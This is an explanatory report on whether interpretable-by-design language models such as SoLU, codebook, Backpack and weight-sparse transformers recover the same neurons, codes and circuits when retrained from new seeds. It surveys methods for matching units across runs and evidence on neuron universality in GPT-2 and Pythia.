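# Do interpretable-by-design language models learn the same units when they are retrained?

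## What are interpretable-by-design language models, and why retrain them?

An interpretable-by-design language model has an architecture or training constraint meant to let people read its internal parts directly. Ordinary language models have few such parts. Their developers write a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well, and nobody decides what any single weight should do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out afterwards what the weights compute by reverse-engineering trained networks into steps a person can follow.

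Interpretable-by-design language models are meant to contain parts, called *units*, whose meaning people can state, such as a neuron that responds to text in capitals or a vector that holds one aspect of a word. Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same recipe end with different weights even when the two models predict text equally well. Retraining a model from a new random start shows whether the same units appear again.

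### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector begins the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, and both write by addition. In the account that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream after two layers is therefore a plain sum (leaving out a rescaling step):

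h₂ = h₀ + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector, and the other terms are the vectors each block added. After the last layer, the model converts the resulting vector into a probability for each possible next token.

Each attention block has several attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much weight to put on each token so far, then copies in a weighted mixture of information from those tokens' positions. A well-studied kind, the induction head, continues repeated sequences. If "A B" has occurred and "A" occurs again, the head puts its weight on the token that followed the first "A", which raises the probability of "B".

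The MLP contains the neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a fixed curve, the activation function. The result is the neuron's activation, one number per token, and the neuron adds its own output vector to the stream, scaled by that number. Because the curve acts on each neuron separately, there is some reason to expect that a single neuron might mean something. There is less reason to expect this of a single coordinate of the residual stream, because in an ordinary transformer one could rotate the whole stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and get the same outputs with entirely different coordinates.

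### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Some neurons respond to only one thing, but many respond to several, and researchers call these polysemantic. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. The simplest explanation is that the network has lumped several features together, though these things may share some deep property that people fail to see. Elhage and colleagues found the problem especially severe in transformer language models.

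The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions, so features have to share them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a network small enough to check by eye. The network compressed five made-up features x into two hidden numbers, h = Wx, then tried to reconstruct all five as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on the more important features. The network kept only the two most important features, at right angles to each other, when all five were always active, but it stored extra features along overlapping directions when each was rarely active.

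When features overlap, one active feature also looks like a faint trace of others. But rare features seldom occur together, and a negative b followed by ReLU removes faint traces, so overlap can still be worthwhile. Language has many rare features. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information about people with only a modest public presence, who presumably come up far less than once in a million tokens.

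Superposition remains a hypothesis in large models. Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and cite a result by Lecomte and colleagues that such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Whatever their cause, polysemantic neurons pose the same practical problem for a person trying to label them.

### Decompose the model afterwards, or build it differently

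One response is post-hoc decomposition, which leaves the trained model unchanged and fits a second model to its activations. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a long list of directions and approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Its training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many directions at once. The original model loses no performance, which is a large advantage when it is already in use.

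But the readable directions belong to the second model and only approximate the first. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) argue that explanations built this way may reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the model's true mechanism. An SAE also starts from its own random seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) cites earlier findings that SAEs fitted to the same activations from different seeds can learn substantially different features.

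The other response is to change the model itself. Elhage and colleagues argue in *Softmax Linear Units* that people who reverse-engineer neural networks are unusual in that they can also design what they study. In the toy network, a penalty on the hidden activations removes superposition but raises the error. In a real language model the increase could be large, because a fixed number of neurons would hold fewer features. The benefit is that the model itself computes with the units being interpreted, so nobody has to translate between two models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents its by-design work as a complement to post-hoc analysis. Barez and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree, which seems right for all four of the designs below.

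*Softmax linear units* (SoLU), from Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, takes the single neuron as its unit and replaces the MLP's activation function with one that shrinks a neuron's value when other neurons in the layer have larger values.

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) replace an activation vector inside the network with the sum of the few most similar vectors from a learned list, the codebook. The unit is one entry in the list, called a code, which is either on or off.

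*Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) introduces *Backpack models*, which give every word in the vocabulary a fixed set of sense vectors. The model makes each prediction from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words in the text so far. The unit is the sense vector, which stays the same in every sentence while its weight in the sum changes.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train *weight-sparse transformers* by holding nearly all the weights at zero, so each neuron connects to only a few residual channels, which are single coordinates of the residual stream. The units are neurons, channels and the circuits they form. A circuit is a small set of neurons, channels and connections that carries out one behaviour.

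### What a new seed changes

A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. In language-model training, the model seed determines the initial parameters and, unless the experimenters control the two separately, the order of the training data. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a "model instance" by its architecture, initial parameters and training dataset. Retraining from a new seed changes the initial parameters but keeps the architecture and dataset the same.

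*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) describes ten GPT models trained for each of three objectives, with only the initial weights varying within an objective. The researchers compared the models' hidden layers across all 45 pairs of runs for each objective. Such sets are rare because each additional seed requires a full training run. Retraining is even more demanding for weight-sparse models, which Gao and colleagues estimate need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable ability.

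Retraining can mean rerunning all or only part of the pipeline, and the two test different things. Tamkin and colleagues make codebook models by inserting codebooks into an already trained model and training it further. Repeating only that last stage with a new seed tests whether the codes are stable for one particular base model, and both runs inherit any accidents of that model's training. Retraining the whole model means training a new base model too. Weight-sparse transformers raise a related problem after training. Gao and colleagues find a circuit by pruning the trained model, and the pruning is itself an optimisation that could give different results on different runs. Two circuits might then differ because the models differ or because the pruning went differently. In this report, "extraction seed" means the randomness in a method applied to a finished model, whether pruning or fitting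 an SAE.

### Reasons to care, and a reason not to

Developers replace models often, so an explanation that took months to work out may describe a model that is no longer in use. In a 2020 essay that Trott quotes, Chris Olah and colleagues write that if features are universal, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of them and look entries up in each new model. If features mostly are not universal, researchers would have to pick a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models converge on the same algorithms, from strong universality, in which their internal representations converge too. They find better support for the weak form, and warn that if only that form holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to others.

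Retraining with a new seed is about the mildest version of this test. A successor model usually differs in size, data and architecture too, so a unit that disappears when only the seed changes is unlikely to survive a real upgrade. This affects the case for weight-sparse models. Gao and colleagues concede that their method will not scale to the most capable models, and hope instead that transformers learn "universal circuit motifs", which people could study in small sparse models and then look for in large dense ones. If two sparse models trained with the same recipe do not share a motif, there is little reason to expect it in a much larger dense model.

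Retraining also helps show where a unit comes from. A unit that appears in every run comes from something the runs share, while one that appears in only one run out of ten depends a good deal on luck. Interpretability alone can't show whether a unit will recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* cites evidence that automatic labelling can attach plausible descriptions to features even in random settings. Recurrence has limits as evidence too, because the runs share an architecture and a tokenizer as well as a language. A sense vector could recur because English has that shade of meaning or because the Backpack design strongly constrains what the model learns, and retraining with new seeds alone can't distinguish these explanations.

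Labelling units by hand also takes a lot of work. In the SoLU study, human evaluators spent one to two minutes on each of 660 neurons. At that pace, 100,000 neurons would take roughly 1,700 to 3,300 hours. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits, which they had picked because they looked simple. If units recur after retraining, researchers can match the new model's units to the old ones and reuse the labels. Otherwise they have to relabel the units after each run and rebuild any control that relies on the labels, such as the codes that Tamkin and colleagues switch on to steer a model towards a topic. Automated labelling makes this problem less pressing. Trott accepts that running automated tools on every new model would reduce the need to generalise from one model to another, but argues that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the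 resulting explanations agree and differ.

Interpretability researchers mostly want general conclusions, which gives them a reason to care whether a retrained model learns the same units. The argument against caring is that an explanation of a model only has to be true of that model. Gao and colleagues, for example, test a circuit within a single model. Freezing every unit outside the circuit at its average value leaves performance on the task intact, while freezing the units inside it ruins performance. An auditor who wants to know how a particular released model reaches its answers needs an account of that model's weights, and the account can be sound even if another training run would have solved the problem differently. Trott discusses this position as "idiographic" research, the study of individual cases, and grants that generalisation is not a concern on such a view.

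That reply does not refute the auditor's position. A unit that never recurs can still be a correct and useful part of an explanation, and failure to recur would not show that a by-design model is unreadable. Failure to recur would count against using the unit as evidence about language or transformers in general, and against any plan to label one model's units and reuse those labels on the next model.

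There is very little direct evidence on whether interpretable-by-design models learn the same units when they are retrained. The survey by Barez and colleagues reports that SAE features change from seed to seed, but it does not compare seeds for the by-design models it covers, which include SoLU and weight-sparse transformers. Most of the relevant evidence comes from ordinary transformers and from SAEs fitted to them.

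## What counts as the same unit in two training runs?

Suppose neuron 7 in one model responds to text in capitals, and a researcher retrains the model from a new seed. Checking neuron 7 in the new model won't show whether it has learned the capitals neuron again, because neuron numbers don't correspond between runs. The researcher needs a rule for pairing up units and must decide how alike two paired units have to be to count as the same. Two reasonable rules can lead to quite different conclusions about the same two models.

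### Neurons have no fixed order

Consider an MLP with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

output = 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 3·ReLU(x₂)

For the input (4, 1), neuron 1 has an activation of 3 and neuron 2 has an activation of 1, so the output is 6 − 3 = 3. Now swap the two neurons, letting each keep its incoming weights, its bias (the constant it adds) and its outgoing weight:

output = −3·ReLU(x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1)

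The output is still 3, and the two versions agree on every other input too. But the neuron that reads x₁ is now number 2.

The same thing works for an MLP of any size. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the MLP as

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where W_in and W_out hold the incoming and outgoing weights, b_in and b_out hold the biases, and σ is the activation function. To reorder the neurons, take a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Replace W_in with PW_in, b_in with Pb_in, and W_out with W_outPᵀ. Since σ acts on each neuron separately, reordering before σ gives the same result as reordering after it, and Pᵀ then puts everything back. A layer of 4,096 neurons, the size in GPT-2 medium, has 4,096! equivalent orderings, a number with about 13,000 digits.

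Training does not favor any of these orderings. Random initialization has the same symmetry, as Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) note in *Convergent Learning*. Every neuron in a layer draws its starting weights from the same distribution, so the capitals neuron is as likely to end up at position 7 as at any other. The exception is a pair of runs that share their initial weights and differ only in data order. Neuron 7 starts out identical in both runs, and the number may identify the same unit for as long as the two copies stay close.

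Renumbering the attention heads in a layer also leaves the model's output unchanged. So does doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. McCann (2026) lists both changes among the symmetries of a small transformer in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. Because neurons can be rescaled this way, the raw size of an activation is partly arbitrary, which matters for measurement.

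### The residual stream can be rotated

Renumbering and rescaling are the only ways to change an MLP's neurons without changing the function the network computes. The residual stream of an ordinary transformer can be changed in many more ways.

Suppose a stream with two channels holds h = (3, 1), and a neuron reads it with weights r = (2, 0). The neuron receives r·h = 6. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees changes them to roughly (1.41, 2.83) and (1.41, 1.41). Their dot product is still 6, although every coordinate has changed and the neuron now reads both channels instead of one.

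Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that this works for a whole transformer. If we apply any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) to the token vectors and to everything the blocks write, and undo it in every matrix that reads from the stream, the outputs stay the same. This holds when the rescaling between blocks is RMSNorm, the simplest version, because RMSNorm only divides a vector by its length, which Q does not change. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) treats the same fact as a security problem, since someone could rotate a copied model to disguise it without affecting its outputs.

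But many models also multiply each channel by its own learned gain during rescaling, and LayerNorm, another common version, subtracts the mean across channels as well. Ashkboos and colleagues fold these operations into the neighbouring weights before rotating the model. According to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), if the gains are left in place, the symmetry generally shrinks to renumbering channels and flipping their signs. So whether a given model can be rotated depends on how much rewriting is allowed first.

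Researchers describe this difference between neurons and channels using the term "privileged basis". A basis is the set of axes used to write a vector as a list of numbers, and it is privileged if something in the architecture or training makes those axes special compared with other directions. The activation function does this for neurons, but nothing in the architecture does it for the channels of an ordinary residual stream, at least once the gains are set aside. Privileged axes are not always readable, and polysemantic neurons are an example.

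Trained models are less symmetric than their architecture. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) randomly rotated a trained 200-million-parameter model. Its loss changed by far less than it varies between seeds, as expected from the architecture's symmetry. Yet in the unrotated model, a typical layer had extremely large values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 channels, which we would not expect if the axes were arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues ruled out LayerNorm and rounding error as causes and provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size of each weight separately and so treats the axes as special. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. It reports that small models trained with plain gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam had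 no privileged residual basis. A retrained model may well have outlier channels again, but there is no reason to expect them at the same channel numbers.

### Five degrees of sameness

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish models that share behaviour, algorithms, the information in their representations, or individual components. For retraining it helps to split things slightly differently, because units can recur as a group without recurring one by one. From the strictest to the loosest:

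1. The same individual unit. One neuron in run B responds to the same text as one neuron in run A, and has the same effect on the output.
2. The same small subspace. A few units in each run jointly carry the same information but divide it up differently. Li and colleagues suggest, for vision networks, that one network might use six filters to represent human faces where another uses five. Five of the six could find partners, and the last would have none.
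3. The same family of units. Both runs contain units of a recognisable type, though the members don't pair off. Gurnee and colleagues describe a family of neurons that each respond to a particular letter. A second run might have such neurons for a different selection of letters.
4. The same algorithm, carried by different units. Trott looked at attention heads that attend to the previous token, across seeds and sizes of the Pythia models, a public suite of language models. They emerged at about the same point in every run, between roughly 512 and 2,000 training steps, but where in the network they formed varied considerably from seed to seed. Trott concludes that these heads are systematic in when they appear but not in where.
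5. The same behaviour only. The models give the same answers by different methods. Gurnee and colleagues cite work on toy models in which several algorithms solve the same task.

The order is not strictly logical, since two models could share most of their neurons and still behave differently because of the rest. But it separates the uses people have in mind. Reusing one model's labels on the next requires the same individual units, or something very close. Gao and colleagues hope to find universal circuit motifs, which requires only that models learn the same algorithm, even if no neuron in one model has a counterpart in another.

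A negative result also shows less than it seems to unless the reader knows which degree of sameness the researchers tested. If they find no single neuron in the second run that matches one from the first, they still don't know whether several neurons together perform the same function or whether that function is absent.

### Correlation and matching

The most common way to compare two neurons from different models is to run both models on the same text and correlate the neurons' activations:

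ρᵢⱼ = E[(aᵢ − μᵢ)(bⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of neuron i in run A and neuron j in run B on the same token, μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation, and E is the average over all tokens. The result is 1 if the two neurons rise and fall exactly together, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Rescaling a neuron does not change the result, which solves the doubling problem. The formula works equally well for on/off units, whose activations are 1 or 0.

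Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so Li and colleagues repeated their matching with mutual information, which measures any kind of statistical dependence. In the first layer, seven of the eight best pairs stayed the same. A more serious limitation is that the matches depend on the text used to compare the neurons. Two neurons that respond similarly on web pages may respond differently on computer code.

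Computing ρ for every pair gives a table. In this invented example, each run has four neurons:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A2 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| A3 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| A4 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Neurons A1, A2 and A3 closely match B2, B4 and B1, respectively. Comparing neurons by number misses these matches because it uses only the diagonal, where the average correlation of 0.065 makes the two runs look unrelated.

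What to do about A4 depends on the matching rule. Best-match pairing gives each neuron in A its most similar neuron in B, even if another neuron has already taken it. A4 goes to B2, and the average is 0.88. One-to-one matching uses each neuron once, and picks the pairing π that makes the total correlation as large as possible:

maximise Σᵢ ρ(i, π(i))

*REPAIR* (2022) notes that a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, solves this exactly. Because B2 is paired with A1, A4 has to be paired with B3, with a score of only 0.15, and the average falls to 0.71. Mutual nearest-neighbour matching keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match. This leaves A4 and B3 unmatched, and the remaining three pairs average 0.90.

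The same table can therefore give 0.88, 0.71 or 0.90. Best-match pairing hides that run A has two neurons where run B has one. One-to-one matching penalises A4 heavily, even though run B contains a very similar neuron. Li and colleagues found that when the two rules disagreed in real networks, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. The choice of rule does not always matter. When *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* switched from best-match to one-to-one matching on SAE features, almost the same set of features had a match.

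*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) uses mutual nearest neighbours to find units that several vision models share, and *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) defines a looser version in which each neuron only has to be among the other's k most similar. Matching by mutual nearest neighbours finds pairs even in pure noise. In an n × n table of unrelated random numbers, each entry has a 1 in 2n − 1 chance of being the largest in both its row and its column, so about n/2 of the n² entries qualify. Two layers of 1,000 unrelated neurons would yield about 500 pairs. The number of pairs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how strongly they are correlated.

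Studies also differ in where they look for a matching unit. Li and colleagues compared only units in the same layer. Gurnee and colleagues searched every layer of the other model and found that the best matches tend to be at similar depths, so restricting the search probably misses few matches for neurons. It could miss more for attention heads, given how much the heads moved in Trott's study.

Another approach is to match neurons by their weights, which doesn't require running the models on text. The same pairing problem arises in research on merging separately trained networks. In that research, *Git Re-Basin* (2022) describes activation matching as a regression restricted to reorderings, and *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) uses both weight and activation matching. Weight matching is awkward in a transformer because a neuron's weights refer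 to residual channels, so one has to line up the two models' channels first.

A natural test for subspaces is to predict a unit in A from a small group of units in B and measure how much of the unit's variation the prediction captures. Li and colleagues did this with a regression that penalises using many units. In the example above, B2 would predict much of the variation in both A1 and A4.

### Cosine similarity needs a shared space

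Units that are vectors, such as SAE features, invite a simpler comparison. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* counts two SAE features as a match at 0.7 or above. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random vectors would almost never come that close. Still, 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and only half of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

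Comparing the directions of units' vectors works for two SAEs fitted to the same model, because their vectors are in the same residual stream. Two separately trained models have different residual streams. If each has its own arbitrary rotation, the "capitals" direction in model A could be perpendicular to the one in model B even though both play the same role.

McCann tested this on nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters each, trained from different seeds. An SAE fitted to the first model failed on the others. In most layers its reconstructions were worse than simply predicting the average activation. McCann then fitted a single rotation between each pair of models, choosing the orthogonal matrix that brought one model's activations as close as possible to the other's on the same text:

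R = argmin over orthogonal O of ‖A_N O − A₀‖

where the rows of A_N and A₀ are the two models' centred activations. After this correction, known as a Procrustes fit, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

That is good evidence that one should align two models before comparing directions, but weaker evidence that their features are the same. After the rotation, the average correlation between a feature's activations in the two models was still only about 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. A rotation can align the large, high-variance parts of two spaces and leave many individual features mismatched.

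McCann also fitted a separate SAE to each model and compared their directions without alignment. The best matches in the middle layers had an average cosine above 0.9. This is puzzling, because if the models differ by a random rotation, the best match among roughly 4,000 directions should have a cosine of only about 0.15. McCann concludes that high cosines can hide a failure to transfer. Another possibility is that the SAEs all started from the same random directions and stayed close to them, which would produce high cosines whatever the models had learned. Fitting the SAEs from different extraction seeds would distinguish these explanations. Under either one, an uncorrected cosine is weak evidence that two models learned the same units.

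Some comparisons avoid the problem because the models share a vocabulary. If a unit adds a vector to the stream, one can score how much more or less likely that vector makes each token, then compare those scores with the scores for a unit from the other run. Both sets of scores refer to the same tokens, however the streams are oriented.

### Comparing sets, and what chance would give

For circuits and other sets of units, the usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index:

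J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two ten-unit circuits that share six units have a Jaccard index of 6/14, or 0.43. If the circuits come from different models, one must match their units before counting any as shared, and any mistakes in the matching lower the score.

Whether a Jaccard index of 0.43 is high depends on how many units there were to choose from. If both circuits were random sets of k units from a pool of N, they would share k²/N units on average. With ten units each from a pool of 1,024, that is about 0.1. The sets would share nothing about 91% of the time, and nearly all the rest of the time they would share one unit, for an index of 1/19. The expected index is therefore about 0.005.

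Now draw both sets from a pool of only 13. Each set leaves out three items, so the two must share at least seven:

| Items shared | Probability | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 42% | 0.54 |
| 8 | 47% | 0.67 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 1.00 |

In the small pool, the index expected by chance is about 0.63, so an overlap of 0.6 is slightly below chance. The same overlap in the large pool would be overwhelming evidence of a shared circuit. This matters in practice because the size of the pool depends on how finely one describes a circuit. A model has far fewer attention heads than neurons, and fewer neurons than connections.

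The rule for choosing units can also make models look more similar than they are. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared circuits from dense and weight-sparse transformers they had trained to predict steps in short proofs. Overlap between the top ten attention heads was high under a fixed selection rule. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. A fixed rule presumably resolves ties the same way in both models, for instance by taking the lowest-numbered head first, and so selects heads with the same numbers even though other heads scored equally well. Overlap between groups of connections was low throughout, and sometimes close to a random baseline.

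Correlations need a baseline as well, because the best of thousands of candidates will look fairly good even if none is a true partner. Gurnee and colleagues built theirs by mixing the activations of each layer with a random matrix, which approximates a rotation. They then calculated an excess correlation for each neuron i, averaged over the other models m:

excessᵢ = mean over m of [max ρ(i, real neurons in m) − max ρ(i, mixed neurons in m)]

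The mixed layer holds essentially the same information as the real one, but its axes are no longer the original neurons. If a neuron correlates equally well with both layers, the other model contains its information but has no individual neuron that matches it. The excess correlation with the real layer over the mixed one therefore helps to distinguish the same individual unit from the same subspace, two of the five degrees above.

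Even identical behaviour needs correcting for luck. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared the multiple-choice answers of Pythia models trained from different seeds using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa settled at about 0.5. If both models spread their answers evenly over four options, chance agreement is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means that they choose the same answer about 62% of the time. Two runs of one recipe therefore differ even in their answers, so perfect agreement between their internals would be surprising.

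### Swapping units and removing them

Correlation measures whether two units are active at the same time, but it doesn't directly measure what they do for the model. Two neurons could respond to the same text but push the model's prediction in opposite directions. Tests that intervene on the model measure a unit's function more directly.

In a substitution test, a researcher replaces a unit with its supposed partner and measures the damage. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) describes one for SAE features at different layers of a single model, scoring the swap by the model's prediction loss and by how well the SAE still reconstructs the activations. For neurons in two models, one could run both on the same text, record the partner's activation on every token, rescale it to the original neuron's mean and spread, and insert it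 in the original's place. A convenient score is

share recovered = (L_removed − L_swapped) / (L_removed − L_original)

where L is the loss with the unit removed, swapped or left alone. If the losses are 3.10, 3.02 and 3.00, the swap recovers 80% of what removal costs. Removing a single neuron usually barely changes the loss, so the denominator can be close to zero and the score very noisy. Swapping many matched units at once helps, and swapping in wrongly matched units shows how much any substitute would recover.

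This swap still uses the original neuron's outgoing weights, so it only tests whether the partner is active at the right times. To test its effect, one can remove each unit from its own model and compare what happens to the outputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this with pairs of SAEs fitted to the same vision model from different extraction seeds. If δ is the change in output from removing a feature, and δ′ is the change from removing its match, the error is

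ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

with both sums taken over the same images. An error of 0 means that the two removals do exactly the same thing. An error of 1 is what one would get if removing the match did nothing at all. Li counted a pair as passing at 0.25 or below, and between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches, or when the second SAE had random directions.

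The spread from 12% to 70% makes it hard to say how far one should trust matched features in general, but the test does show why direction alone isn't enough. At the layer where the features act, the same kind of error works out as

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. Suppose two features point in exactly the same direction (c = 1) and are equally strong (r = 1), but their activations have a cosine of only 0.5. The error is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. By this measure, removing the match is no better than removing nothing. In fairness to cosines, Li could predict whether a pair would pass with at most 3.4% errors by combining two of them, one for the direction that a feature writes and one for the direction that it reads. But these SAEs shared a model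 and therefore a space.

### How well does a method agree with itself?

The floor for a comparison is the agreement expected by chance. The ceiling is the agreement that the same method reaches when run twice on the same model, and it can be well below 1.

SAEs are the clearest case of units changing without any retraining. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* fitted 96 SAEs to one layer of one GPT-2 model, changing only the extraction seed. On average, a feature in one SAE had a match, defined as a cosine of at least 0.7, in about 75% of the other 95. Researchers who fitted one SAE to each of two retrained models and found 70% agreement might conclude that retraining had changed 30% of the features, when variation between SAE fits could account for most of that difference.

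One way to use both limits is to rescale the raw score:

(observed − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

Suppose the circuits from two retrained models have a Jaccard index of 0.30, compared with 0.40 for repeated extractions from one model and 0.005 for chance. On a scale where chance is 0 and repeated extraction is 1, the two models score about 0.75, so most of the apparent disagreement comes from the extraction. If repeated extraction had given 0.95, the same 0.30 would be strong evidence that the models differ. When the overlap between repeated extractions is very low, the method has little power to detect a change between models.

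Researchers can read neurons, codes and sense vectors directly from a finished interpretable-by-design model, so on the same text the ceiling on agreement is essentially 1. Developers of these models could make more use of this advantage, which circuits found by pruning do not have.

### Initial weights, data order and extraction seed

If two runs differ, the cause could be their initial weights, the order of their training data, or the extraction seed. Repeating the extraction on one model shows the effect of the extraction seed. Separating the effects of initial weights and data order requires runs that vary only one of them, and most sets of retrained models don't include such runs.

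PolyPythias, the main public collection of retrained language models, adds nine new runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In these runs, the seed changes the initial weights and the data together. The training software shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so each run trains on the same documents in a different order, cut and joined in different places. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore use the term "batch composition" instead of data order.

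The collection also has six runs at 160 million parameters meant to separate the two causes. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, three vary only the data order and three vary only the initial weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used these runs to study how different kinds of text contribute over the course of training, and found a hint that data order matters somewhat more than initial weights.

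That hint now looks doubtful. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked the released files and reports that the "weight-seed" models are really a perturbed reproduction of the original model, with the same initialisation and data order. The "data-seed" models do share the original's initial weights, but their data orders don't match the documented ones. If this is right, comparing the weight-seed models with each other reveals little about the effect of new initial weights, which would explain why initial weights seemed to matter less.

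The same check also showed that, by the end of training, the weights of the weight-seed models were about as far from the original model's as those of the data-seed models were. A small disturbance had grown as large as the effect of reordering all the data. In a systematic study, *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) had likewise found that every source of randomness they tested made the resulting models differ by a similar amount. Changing a single bit of the initial parameters was enough to produce this effect. They attribute this to the instability of training, which amplifies any difference, however small.

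Neither result is about units. Two models' weights can be far apart because their neurons have different roles or because the same roles are filled by different neurons, and weight distance can't distinguish these cases. The initial weights may determine which neuron takes a role, while the data determine which roles exist. Testing that would take runs with verified seeds and one of the matching methods above. For now, the safest comparisons are between ordinary PolyPythias runs, in which both the initial weights and the data order change, although they can't show which of the two caused a difference.

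## How reproducible are ordinary neurons and sparse autoencoder features?

Few neurons in an ordinary language model have a close counterpart in a retrained copy. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features have one more often, but how much more often depends on the type of SAE and how long it trains. These results are the baseline for interpretable-by-design models, since a design meant to produce meaningful units should reproduce them more often than ordinary training does.

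### Ordinary neurons in GPT-2

The usual starting point is a 2024 study by Gurnee and colleagues. They ran GPT-2 models of two sizes, with five training seeds for each, on 100 million tokens of text and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four of the same size. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation, which subtracts the best match in a randomly mixed layer, was above 0.5. This test is demanding, because a neuron whose best matches in the mixed layers average 0.2 needs best matches among real neurons that average more than 0.7.

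Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) passed the test for universality, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The last two models have similar dimensions, so size alone doesn't explain the difference between them, which surprised Gurnee and colleagues. They also say there is no principled threshold for calling a neuron universal.

Universal neurons, the ones that did recur, usually had a good match in every run. Their correlation with the best-matching model was on average only 0.105 higher than with the worst-matching one. They also differed from other neurons in having large weights and strongly negative biases. They were mostly inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a single thing, whereas the other neurons' activations roughly followed a bell curve. One universal neuron responds when the previous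 token contains a comma, another responds to medical text, and a third makes the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050.

This gives some reason for optimism about interpretable-by-design models. If readable neurons are the ones that recur when a model is retrained, an architecture that makes more neurons readable might make more of them recur, though a correlation within ordinary models can't establish that.

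Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training. A quarter of the way through, 4.74% of neurons were already universal, and three quarters of the way through, 5.71% were. Over 80% of universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and over 90% in the last two layers. The share of universal neurons depends heavily on the excess correlation threshold. At the last checkpoint, 11.33% of neurons counted as universal at a threshold of 0.4 and only 2.41% at 0.6.

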